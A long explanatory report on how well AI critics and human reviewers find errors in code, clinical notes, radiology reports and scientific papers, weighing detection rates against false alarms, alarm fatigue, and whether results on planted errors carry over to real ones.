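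*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026 on 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. It rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every setting, so more effort improved detection without adding false alarms. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, going from low to medium effort caught eight more wrong patches but added five false alarms.

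For Opus, catching each extra wrong patch cost 41 cents in computing when thinking effort rose from low to medium, and $2.30 when it rose from medium to high. Ten minutes of a programmer's time usually costs more than either. Raising the effort can therefore be a cheaper way to catch bugs than lowering the cut-off, which gives people more flags to check.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task may not have required what the stricter tests checked, so accepting them may have been right. Without those 32 patches, Opus still did better at high effort, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

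### Should a critic be stricter in training?

False alarms matter less when nobody has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic used to train a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes it over-sensitive. Such a critic can also be given extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. A critic that people use has to work with vague requests and unwritten conventions, and its users have to trust it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore advise against using the same critic for both jobs.

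This is a good argument when false alarms are scattered. If a critic wrongly flags one program for its loop and another for its error message, the model learns little from either. But if it flags the same harmless habit every time, training will remove that habit from everything the model writes. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a model trained too hard to satisfy its critic may become overly cautious. They don't report an experiment on how many false alarms training can tolerate, and the CriticGPT team left that question open too.

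### Asking for a fix

Some ways of asking for a review unintentionally produce more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs in HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

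| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when they also had to supply a fix than when they gave only a verdict. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects.

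For GPT-4o, the number of correct programs rejected rose from 43 to 120, while the number of buggy programs accepted fell from four to zero. That is 77 more false alarms for four more bugs caught, or about 19 per bug, in a test where half the programs were buggy. If only one program in 20 were buggy, the same error rates would mean about 370 more false alarms for each extra bug caught.

The models had to give their verdict before explaining it, so they could not have used the explanation to work out the answer. This may be why the result differs from the chip-design test, in which GPT-4.1 did better when it worked through the design before giving a verdict.

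Of the model's false rejections, 48% were for supposed errors in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were for not meeting a requirement that was not in the task.

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen run the model's proposed fix alongside the original program. If both pass the tests and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and they drop the objection. On HumanEval, this cut GPT-4o's false rejections from 71% to 23%, and its acceptance of buggy programs rose only from 0% to 1.8%. However, the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key. A project with weaker tests would probably benefit less.

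These models are old, and newer ones may react differently, but instructions still mattered in a September 2026 test. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, planted flaws in 48 backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past market data, and made a clean copy of each. With a general prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash identified 35 of the 48 flaws in the code but also flagged 45 of the 48 clean copies. With a list of possible flaws, it identified all 48 and flagged ten clean copies. When also told that clean backtests were common, it still identified every flaw and flagged no clean copies.

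The right instructions can therefore improve precision and detection together. But this test was easy once the model had the list, so it might not have revealed a small loss of detection. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini, an older model, still flagged 38 clean copies. Telling DeepSeek to act as a "skeptical reviewer" brought back five false alarms and caught no additional errors, since the model was already catching them all.

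### When people stop checking

The cost rule treats each false alarm separately, but people's reactions depend on how many they have already had. Designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold very low to miss as little as possible, so most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that people who experience this often trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or less often. In medicine, this is called *alarm fatigue* or *alert fatigue*.

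Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners whose computers reminded them about vaccines, screening and other recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But their response to new reminders did not decline over the following months, so the problem seems to be the number and repetition of alerts rather than clinicians getting used to them.

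This study did not assign the number of reminders at random, and clinicians who get many may also have more complicated patients. Clinicians are often right to override an alert, so low acceptance isn't always a bad sign. It is more worrying when staff stop looking at alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of hospital monitoring, describes staff who ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off.

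Experiments with drivers have had mixed results on whether false alarms weaken responses to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning moved over more slowly at the next real one, but two false warnings slowed drivers no more than one did. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about as often whatever the false-alarm rate.

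There is less evidence about programmers. Zhang and colleagues found no human activity after the AI review in more than half of 518,000 merged code changes. The developers may have read the comments and found them useless, or never read them. Some of the tools also run inside automated systems where nobody is expected to reply.

Even moderate fatigue could reverse the choice between the two invented critics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are buggy, and developers check all of B's flags but skip some of A's at random. A then catches more bugs than B only if they check more than about 63% of its flags (25 ÷ 40). If they check half, A catches 20 bugs and B catches 25, and checking A's flags still takes about 12 hours longer.

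## Who finds more on the same material: people, AI critics or both together?

In medicine, the field with the most direct comparisons, AI critics now match or beat most doctors at proofreading reports. Giving a person an AI review does not necessarily help them find more errors. In a 2024 controlled experiment, developers who started from an AI review found no more of the planted problems than developers who worked alone.

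The BMJ's reviewers and the AI reviewers of scientific papers were tested on different errors, so their results can't be compared directly. In the CriticGPT study, the model and the contractors looked for the same planted bugs, and the model caught more.

### Two doctors and a set of clinical notes

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) tested AI models and two doctors on clinical notes, which record a patient's condition and treatment. Each note had either no error or one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unsuitable drug. Reviewers had to decide whether there was an error and, if so, identify the sentence containing it. The models checked 925 notes, and the doctors checked 569 of them.

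The table shows detection rates and false alarms, calculated from the published accuracy and the rates for each type of error. The doctors' figures are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the doctors' notes had the same mix of errors as the full set.

| Reviewer | Flagged notes with an error | Identified the wrong sentence in them | Flagged clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95% | 83% | 62% |
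| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 54% | 22% |
| Doctor 1 | about 81% | about 66% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | about 71% | about 66% | about 28% |

OpenAI's o1-preview caught the most errors, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the clean notes, so a hospital using it would have had to check many notes that had no errors. Frequent flagging only partly explains its high score, because it also picked out the right sentence more often than either doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the first doctor raised false alarms about equally often, but the doctor caught many more errors.

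About two thirds of the notes came from medical exam questions, with a wrong answer written into the text. The rest were real hospital notes that weren't in any model's training data. o1-preview's accuracy was 73% on the exam notes and 58% on the hospital notes, and Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that models do better on the kind of text they were trained on. But Claude did better on the hospital notes than on the exam notes, and the two doctors disagreed about which set was harder, so this can't fully explain the gap.

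These models date from 2024, and the results say little about how current models would compare with the same two doctors.

### Proofreading radiology reports

Radiologists describe what they see in a scan and then summarize it in a conclusion called the *impression*. Dictating or typing quickly leads to errors. A report may describe a fracture in the left hand and later place it in the right, or say centimeters instead of millimeters when giving the size of a growth.

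In one of the first direct comparisons, Roman Gertz and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne planted 150 errors in 100 radiology reports, mixed these with 100 clean ones, and gave all 200 to GPT-4 and six radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). Kim, Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on reports of head scans in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (2025).

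Two studies used newer models and Chinese reports. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with 12 radiologists on 100 reports, half of them with planted errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 and three radiologists 300 reports with natural errors that two senior colleagues had already confirmed.

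| Study | Errors | Model | Found by the model | Found by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA, April 2024 | 150 planted | GPT-4 | 83% | 89% for seniors, 80% for the others |
| Kim and colleagues, January 2025 | Planted factual errors | GPT-4 | 89% | 33% to 69% |
| *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports*, 2026 | 64 planted | DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 36% to 73% |
| The same, with example reports in the prompt | 64 planted | DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 52% to 94% |
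| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | 335 natural | Qwen3 | 96% | 45% to 67% |

The models beat the less experienced radiologists in most of these tests, but the best senior radiologists sometimes did better than the models. The top reader in the Cologne study found 95% of the errors, and one senior radiologist in the DeepSeek study found 94%.

The prompt mattered here as well. With six example reports added, DeepSeek-R1 found 54 of the 64 errors instead of 39, and all 12 omissions instead of three. The comparison group for the second run was a different six radiologists, who averaged 70%, while the first six averaged 59%. The model's lead over the average radiologist therefore grew by less than its score did.

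DeepSeek-R1 raised false alarms on 4% to 5% of the reports, within the 2% to 8% range for individual radiologists, so its higher detection rate did not come from flagging more. In a further set of reports from two other hospitals, where half the reports had failed quality control, it also found 95% of 60 natural errors, compared with 72% for an attending radiologist and 62% for a resident.

#### Why is the gap so wide?

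All of these tests measure proofreading rather than medical judgement. A reviewer can find most of the errors by comparing one part of the report with another, and nobody had to decide whether the report matched the scan. Wang and colleagues' radiologists saw only the text, whereas radiologists in routine work also have the scan and may notice a mistake because the text doesn't fit it.

Reviewers also got credit for an error only if they put it in the right one of five categories. A radiologist who noticed that left and right were swapped in a report, but filed this as an inconsistency, got no credit. The three radiologists had practised the categories on only five reports, so the gap in simply noticing errors is probably smaller than the one in the table. Every report contained an error, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the radiologists raised more false alarms.

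Qwen3's results on the hospital's whole collection help with that last problem. About 4.6% of the 95,582 reports contained an error, and 90% of the reports that Qwen3 flagged did contain one. GPT-4 had much lower precision when Kim and colleagues ran it on 10,000 reports that doctors considered free of errors. It raised only 96 flags, and just 5% of them were right. With so few errors left to find, nearly any flag was bound to be wrong, but the model still found about five errors that the doctors had overlooked.

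#### Errors that a radiologist would spot at once

An AI critic with good average results can still be oddly weak on some kinds of error. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four altered versions of each of 256 radiology reports, planting one error in each version. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, flagged 66.5% of the 1,024 altered reports. It flagged nearly 80% of those with contradictory diagnoses or unsuitable recommendations, but only about 41% of those with physically impossible findings.

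One impossible finding was "metal calcifications" in the brain. Calcifications are calcium deposits, so they can't be made of metal, and Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues write that any radiologist would recognize the error immediately. But they did not test this on radiologists, and without error-free reports in the study, they could not measure how often GPT-4.1 flags a report without good reason. They used a basic prompt, and better instructions might have helped.

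If the findings about radiologists are right, people and models sometimes miss very different errors. A radiologist working with GPT-4.1 could then catch far more errors than either would alone, as long as the radiologist still read the whole report.

### What about papers, accounts and spreadsheets?

There is much less evidence from peer review. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, a review of earlier research, reports that GPT-4 found seven of the 13 errors that Liu and Shah had planted in research papers, and describes this as comparable to human reviewers. With so few errors, GPT-4's detection rate of 54% has an uncertainty range of about 25% to 81%, so a model much better or much worse than the typical reviewer could easily have got the same score.

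Other studies compare human and AI reviews of the same papers but have no list of known errors. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers for manuscripts* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini with those of 324 ophthalmologists on 300 manuscripts. This kind of comparison can show whether models and people raise similar points or recommend the same decision, but not who missed more errors.

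The accounting and spreadsheet experiments described earlier tested only people, so their detection rates don't show whether an AI critic would do better on the canoe company's audit file or Galletta's one-page spreadsheet. Testing one would be easy, since the researchers already have the altered files and the answer keys. The BMJ's papers could be used in the same way, provided that the models had not seen them or the published originals in training.

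### Do people find more with a critic's help?

Researchers at OpenAI first showed in 2022 that model-written critiques can help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models on human-written critiques of short summaries. Each summary answered a question about a longer passage. Other people then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with the model's critiques.

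People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some of the summaries contained natural errors by models or people, and others contained errors that people had planted to mislead the reader. The critiques helped with both kinds. The 50% compares the flaws people found with and without help, so it doesn't show what share of all the flaws they still missed.

Two years later, contractors in the CriticGPT study also covered more of the problems in a piece of code when they started from the model's critique. Neither result guarantees that such help will work in ordinary code review, where the reviewer has to search a longer program and decide when to stop.

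### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this in a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The experiment used six small programs, including a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, each in a Java and a Python version. The 12 versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines and contained 48 planted issues in total. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or a comment that no longer matched the code, made the program harder to maintain. About three in ten were functional defects, such as faulty logic.

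The developers reviewed programs under three conditions:

- In the manual condition, they worked without any AI review.
- In the AI condition, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4. The prompt simply asked for a detailed code review.
- In the perfect-review condition, they started from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that it was automatic.

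The researchers analyzed 24 reviews from each condition, matched so that every condition covered the same programs equally often. The table shows the main results.

| | Manual | AI review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the supplied review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
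| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The AI reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews found about the same share of the issues as developers who had no help.

They did report more issues overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and those that ChatGPT added averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only loosely, so the exact averages are not very reliable, but the planted issues were clearly more serious. ChatGPT missed some bad bugs among them, including a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8.

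The developers kept most of the issues the AI raised. Tufano and colleagues report a figure of 89%, but the averages in the table give 81% (7.1 of 8.8 issues per AI review). The 89% is probably an average of each review's percentage, which gives a review with two issues as much weight as one with 14.

#### Looking where the AI pointed

Not counting the points they kept from the AI review, the developers added an average of 4.7 issues, compared with the 7.7 they reported when working alone. Part of this drop is harmless, because they didn't need to report issues that were already on the list.

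More worryingly, developers with an AI review tended to comment on the same lines, the ones the AI had picked out, while those who worked alone commented on different parts of the program from one another. A typical review covered about as many lines in each condition. In one number-conversion program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues from three reviewers who had the AI's help.

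Pooling several reviewers' findings helps less when they all start from the same AI review, because they are more likely to miss the same issues. A team might not notice this from any single review, because each looks longer and covers as much code as before.

The narrower search may have caused the disappointing detection rate. Suppose a developer who finds half of the issues alone receives a review with 42% of them. If the developer searches as hard as before and is just as likely to find the issues the AI missed, the total should be 42% plus half of the remaining 58%, or 71%, but the developers' median was 50%.

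Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased the developers, who barely looked for issues it hadn't raised. Alternatively, the AI may have found mostly easy issues that the developers would have found anyway, so its review would have added little even if they had searched every line. The pattern of comments supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. Adding the AI's comments to the reviews that developers wrote alone would help distinguish the two explanations. If the combined lists contained far more than half of the planted issues, overlap between what the AI and the developers found could not explain the result.

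The experiment was also small. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of finding an issue were almost exactly the same with the AI's help as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to twice the odds. For someone who finds 50% of the issues alone, that range means finding anywhere from 33% to 66% with help. The experiment found no benefit, but it can't rule out a fairly large one.

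#### What the perfect review isolates

An AI review may fail to help because it misses too much or because people don't use it well. The perfect review missed nothing, and the developers kept practically all of its points, so they were willing to accept correct criticism. With the ordinary AI review, they were limited by the problems that the AI missed and they did not find themselves.

False alarms were not the only reason AI help took time, since even correct comments have to be checked. The perfect review contained no false alarms, yet reviews that used it took 15 minutes longer on average than manual ones. The differences in time were not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a time saving.

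It is less clear how carefully the developers checked the supplied comments. These were already in the review and stayed there unless a developer deleted them, so keeping a correct one took no effort. A fourth condition, with a review full of plausible but false complaints, would have shown whether developers keep good comments because they have verified them or simply because they are there.

### An AI review first, or only on request?

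GPT-4 is an old model, and current AI critics find a much larger share of bugs. It is unclear whether the experiment would give the same result with one of them. A 2025 study examined the same risk with a newer model but did not count errors.

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues built an assistant on OpenAI's o4-mini and tested it at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two real changes to the company's code. For one change, the assistant provided a summary and a list of possible problems before the employee began. For the other, it responded only when asked a question. The researchers included the second mode partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that highlighting some lines can draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the code.

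Most participants preferred to get the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. In interviews, several said the assistant had pointed out things they might have missed, and one guessed that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with such a tool.

Others worried about relying on the AI too much. One engineer felt influenced by its list and said, "I feel like maybe I could miss something else." The engineer suggested that the person look for issues first and then ask the AI whether there are any more.

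These are opinions from ten people at one company, and people can't report the errors they failed to notice. The developers in Tufano's experiment were about equally confident in all three conditions, although the share of planted issues they found ranged from half to all. A preference for seeing the AI's review first therefore doesn't show that reviewers find more errors that way. Seeing it first may even be riskier for unfamiliar code, where a reviewer is least able to notice what the AI left out.

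### When help raises the detection rate and when it lowers it

The critic's list adds the errors that the person would have missed, but it may also stop the person from finding others. If the person keeps every correct point on the list, then:

detection rate with help = critic's rate + (1 − critic's rate) × share of the remaining errors that the person finds

The table applies this to a person who finds 50% of the errors alone. The middle columns show the result if the person either still finds 50% of the errors the critic missed or stops searching. The last column shows how many of the errors the critic missed the person has to find to do as well as they would alone.

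| Critic's detection rate | Person keeps searching | Person adds nothing | Needed to match 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 38% of the rest |
| 42% | 71% | 42% | 14% of the rest |
| 75% | 88% | 75% | none |

With a weak critic, a person who stops searching finds far fewer errors than one who had no help. With a critic that finds 75% of the errors, even a person who adds nothing ends up with more than they would have found alone. Narrowed attention is a smaller problem for this person, but it still lowers the share of errors found by 13 percentage points compared with a full search. For an expert who would find 90% alone, the same critic could do real harm, because the expert would have to find 60% of the errors it missed just to match their unaided result.

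The average detection rate can also rise while reviewers find fewer errors of particular kinds. A radiologist who reads only the sentences that GPT-4.1 flags may catch more contradictions but miss the metal calcifications, which they would have found by reading the rest of the report. People are most useful for catching those errors.

Guiding people's attention can also help them. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which showing 85 reviewers existing comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. They also cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in files listed early. Attention is limited even without an AI critic, and a list can direct it to the right places, but there is a danger that people will treat the list as complete.

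Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished a first review, much as the engineer at WirelessCar suggested, but neither study tested this order. The person would search the whole program without knowing where the AI had looked. The AI's list could then only add to the result, unless people put less effort into the first review because they expect a second. This order would not save any time, since somebody has to do a full review and then check the AI's comments.

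## Do results on planted errors hold for real ones?

The share of planted errors a reviewer finds is only a rough guide to the share of real errors they will find. It can be too high or too low, depending on how closely the planted errors resemble the mistakes authors make. A critic that finds nearly every planted error may also report dozens of false alarms on a real paper.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

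Software testers have long planted errors for a second purpose, to estimate how many natural errors a program still contains. If reviewers find half of the planted errors, the reasoning goes, they have probably found about half of the natural ones too. Suppose a tester plants S errors, and reviewers find s of them along with n natural errors. Then:

estimated number of natural errors = n × S ÷ s

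If reviewers find 10 of 20 planted errors and 8 natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is 8 × 20 ÷ 10 = 16, which would leave 8 undetected.

This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. Finding 10 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate from about 27% to 73%, which would put the number of natural errors between 11 and 29. Somebody also has to confirm that the 8 natural errors are real, since every false alarm among them inflates the estimate.

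A more serious problem is that the formula assumes natural errors are exactly as easy to find as planted ones. The table shows what happens in the same example if they aren't. The formula gives 8 remaining errors in every row.

| True detection rate for natural errors | Natural errors in total | Natural errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 25% | 32 | 24 |
| 10% | 80 | 72 |

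Litvak suggests estimating each type of error separately. If AI critics catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, we would assume that papers contain ten times as many natural errors of that type as the critics report. Suppose a critic finds 6 of 10 planted wrong numbers and 1 of 10 planted omissions, and reports 6 natural wrong numbers and 2 natural omissions. Combining the two types gives an estimate of 8 × 20 ÷ 7, or about 23 natural errors. Estimating them separately gives 10 wrong numbers and 20 omissions, or 30 in total.

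The method works only for error types that critics sometimes catch. If they never catch a type, the formula divides zero by zero and can't estimate how many natural errors of that type there are. Litvak thinks the method probably won't work yet, since some of the planted omissions were missed by every system.

### A checker and 2,500 published papers

The December 2025 study by Bianchi and colleagues provides the numbers needed to try the formula on real papers. Their checker ran GPT-5 twice, first to list a paper's objective mistakes and then to remove false alarms. To measure its detection rate, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on errors in mathematics (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%).

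In the 60 published papers that people checked by hand, the checker found 263 confirmed errors. If it caught 60% of the errors in those papers, they contained about 438 (263 ÷ 0.6), and it missed about 175, or three per paper. Bianchi and colleagues don't make this calculation and say only that their counts are probably conservative.

The true number may well be higher. The authors and reviewers had already read these papers and presumably removed many of the easy errors, whereas nobody had screened the planted errors this way. The checker may therefore find a smaller share of the remaining natural errors than of the planted ones. If it finds only 40% of them, the 60 papers contain about 660 natural errors.

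People judged 86 of the 263 surviving errors to be substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

The false alarms came mostly from unusual notation and from faulty conversion of the papers into text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error. A detection rate on planted errors would not reveal this weakness.

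#### Are papers getting worse?

Bianchi and colleagues also counted flagged mistakes by year, for two conferences (NeurIPS and ICLR) and a journal (TMLR).

| Venue | Earliest papers | 2025 papers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 per paper (2021) | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR | 4.1 per paper (2018) | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR | 5.0 per paper (2022–2023) | 5.5 | 10% |

Longer appendices can't fully explain the rise. When the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, the number of mistakes still went up.

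But these flags are unconfirmed, and they show a real increase only if the checker's detection rate and precision stayed about the same from year to year. The study measured one on five papers and the other on 60, which is too few to check that. GPT-5 might, for example, raise more false alarms on papers from 2025 because its training data ends before them. That wouldn't explain an increase among older papers, though, so I would be surprised if it accounted for the whole trend.

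### Errors that authors have admitted

Another way to test AI critics on natural errors is to collect errors that people have already found. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* to build a benchmark called SPOT. They searched a collection of withdrawn papers and PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published work. They kept only errors that the original authors had acknowledged and that a reader could find from the paper alone.

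This left 91 errors in 83 papers from 2024 or later. Authors had corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32. The largest groups were 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 mismatches between numbers in different parts of a paper.

The models received each paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, found 21.1% of the known errors with a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, finding 10.1% with a precision of 3.1%. The models rarely found the same errors from one run to the next. When Son and colleagues pooled four runs of o3, its detection rate rose to 37.8%.

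Detection rates varied widely by type of error. In four runs, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of the duplicated images. The tests of AI reviewers described earlier mostly planted errors in text, numbers and equations, so their results are weak evidence of how well AI reviewers detect errors like duplicated images.

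#### Is 6% the real precision?

Results on planted errors probably do not hold for real ones. In scoring models on the SPOT benchmark, Son and colleagues counted every report that did not match a known error as a false alarm. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, points out that the resulting figure is not the share of a model's criticisms that are true, and that SPOT's answer key missed at least one genuine error.

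If most papers contain several natural errors, as Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest, even an excellent reviewer would have low measured precision. A reviewer that found a paper's only listed error and four other real ones would have a measured precision of 20%, because the other four would count as false alarms. This helps explain why one study reported a precision of 6% and Bianchi's team reported 83%, although Bianchi's team also used a newer model and a second pass to remove false alarms.

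Still, many of o3's reports were probably wrong. Experts who examined some of the models' answers in mathematics and materials science found misunderstandings typical of students. Son and colleagues thought the models were highly unlikely to be finding real errors outside the list.

#### The 2026 rerun

A year later, Google researchers repeated part of the test with 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, all from mathematics and computer science papers (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). With a single prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (90%).

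The tool divides a paper into sections and spends more computing power on the difficult ones. A separate agent examines each section with access to the full paper, and a final agent merges the reports and searches the web to remove invented problems. Gemini with a single prompt accepted a false mathematical claim in one paper, while the tool constructed a counterexample to the paper's main theorem.

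Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the 21.1% from 2025, but that rate covers all of SPOT, including the images that o3 could not handle. A fairer baseline is about 35%, o3's rate in a single run on the part of the benchmark that doesn't depend on figures. The 2025 scoring was also stricter. It required the model to locate the error correctly, whereas the Google team accepted any logically equivalent description of the error and checked every decision by hand.

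The retractions and corrections are public, so the training data of newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, may contain some of the answers. The rerun also didn't report precision, so we don't know how many false alarms the model raised in addition to its 26 catches.

Better evidence that such a tool finds unknown errors comes from two conferences that offered it to authors before they submitted their papers. The tool, which used an older Gemini model, reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, 12% of 124 respondents at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, said it had found a significant gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 35% of 733 respondents said the same. These were natural errors that nobody had reported before.

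Authors with something to report may have been more likely to respond. Only 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, so false alarms were common.

#### Natural errors that somebody found

Lists of natural errors have their own bias, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. SPOT's errors got past their authors, but somebody later found them. The same is true of the bugs in CRBugBench and the natural errors in the CriticGPT study. A critic's detection rate on such a list may therefore be higher than its rate on all the natural errors in the same work. Planted errors avoid this bias, because the tester can plant an error that no reviewer has ever caught.

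### One critic, two kinds of error

The most direct check is to give the same critic both planted and natural errors. In radiology reports, DeepSeek-R1 found a larger share of the natural errors than of the planted ones, but the hospitals' quality control had already caught the natural ones.

A good score on planted errors can also be useless for predicting false alarms. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks scientific manuscripts. Its developers planted 68 errors in 30 real papers, all of them citations or cross-references that pointed to nothing. The program found 67 and raised no false alarms. But when the developers ran all of its checks on the papers, it reported 1,755 problems in the 27 it could process, or 65 per paper. About three quarters concerned whether a cited work exists, and most of these arose because the program searched for references by title and failed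 to find the right match. The planted errors tested only the program's simplest checks, and the false alarms came from others.

#### Can a tester correct for the mix?

If natural errors have a different mix of types from planted ones, reweighting the results by type seems natural. Zubeldia and colleagues tried something like this to explain why AI reviewers without tools found 47.4% of the planted citation errors in machine learning papers but only 16.7% of those in astrophysics papers. The machine learning set had more errors that anyone who knows the field could reject at once.

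If the machine learning papers had contained the same mix of errors as the astrophysics papers, the models would still have found 39.6% of them. The mix therefore explains only about a quarter of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to how well the models know each field. Even with the right mix of errors, a tester could get the wrong detection rate by planting them in papers from the wrong fields.

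#### Comparisons carry over better than rates

Methods that help critics find planted errors seem to help with natural ones too. Splitting a review into smaller tasks raised detection of planted errors in tests by Nguyen and colleagues and at the AAAI conference. It also helped Google's tool find the natural errors in SPOT.

*Dude* (2026) reports a similar gain on another kind of natural error, differences between what a paper describes and what its published code does. In 20 recent papers, GPT-5.4 working alone found 29 of 55 confirmed discrepancies, with 91% precision. A multi-agent system using the same model found 45, with 94% precision. The papers may contain other, unconfirmed discrepancies, so the detection rates are useful mainly for comparing the two methods.

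A team choosing between critics can therefore learn a lot from planted errors if it measures false alarms separately. These results are much weaker evidence of how many errors remain in the team's own work.

### When an AI made the mistake

AI models now write much of the work that AI critics review. Whoever plants an error knows it is wrong, but a model often fails to recognize its own natural errors, and a critic built on the same model may accept them for the same reason.

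Suppose a critic finds 80% of careless slips but only 10% of errors that come from a false belief it shares with the author. A tester plants 20 slips, and the critic finds 16. The work also contains 10 natural slips, of which the critic finds eight, and 10 natural errors due to shared beliefs, of which it finds one. The formula then gives 9 × 20 ÷ 16, or about 11 natural errors in total, so the tester would think that only about two remained. In fact, 11 would remain, nine of them due to shared beliefs.

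These rates are invented. It is hard to say how common shared false beliefs are, but they clearly don't account for all AI errors. CriticGPT caught many natural errors in ChatGPT's code, even though it and the version of ChatGPT it reviewed were both based on GPT-4. OpenAI's later code reviewer found fewer bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, but the AI-written code may simply have been harder to check. Results on AI models' natural errors range from almost perfect on small chip designs to little better than chance on finished software, so the kind of work also matters a great deal.

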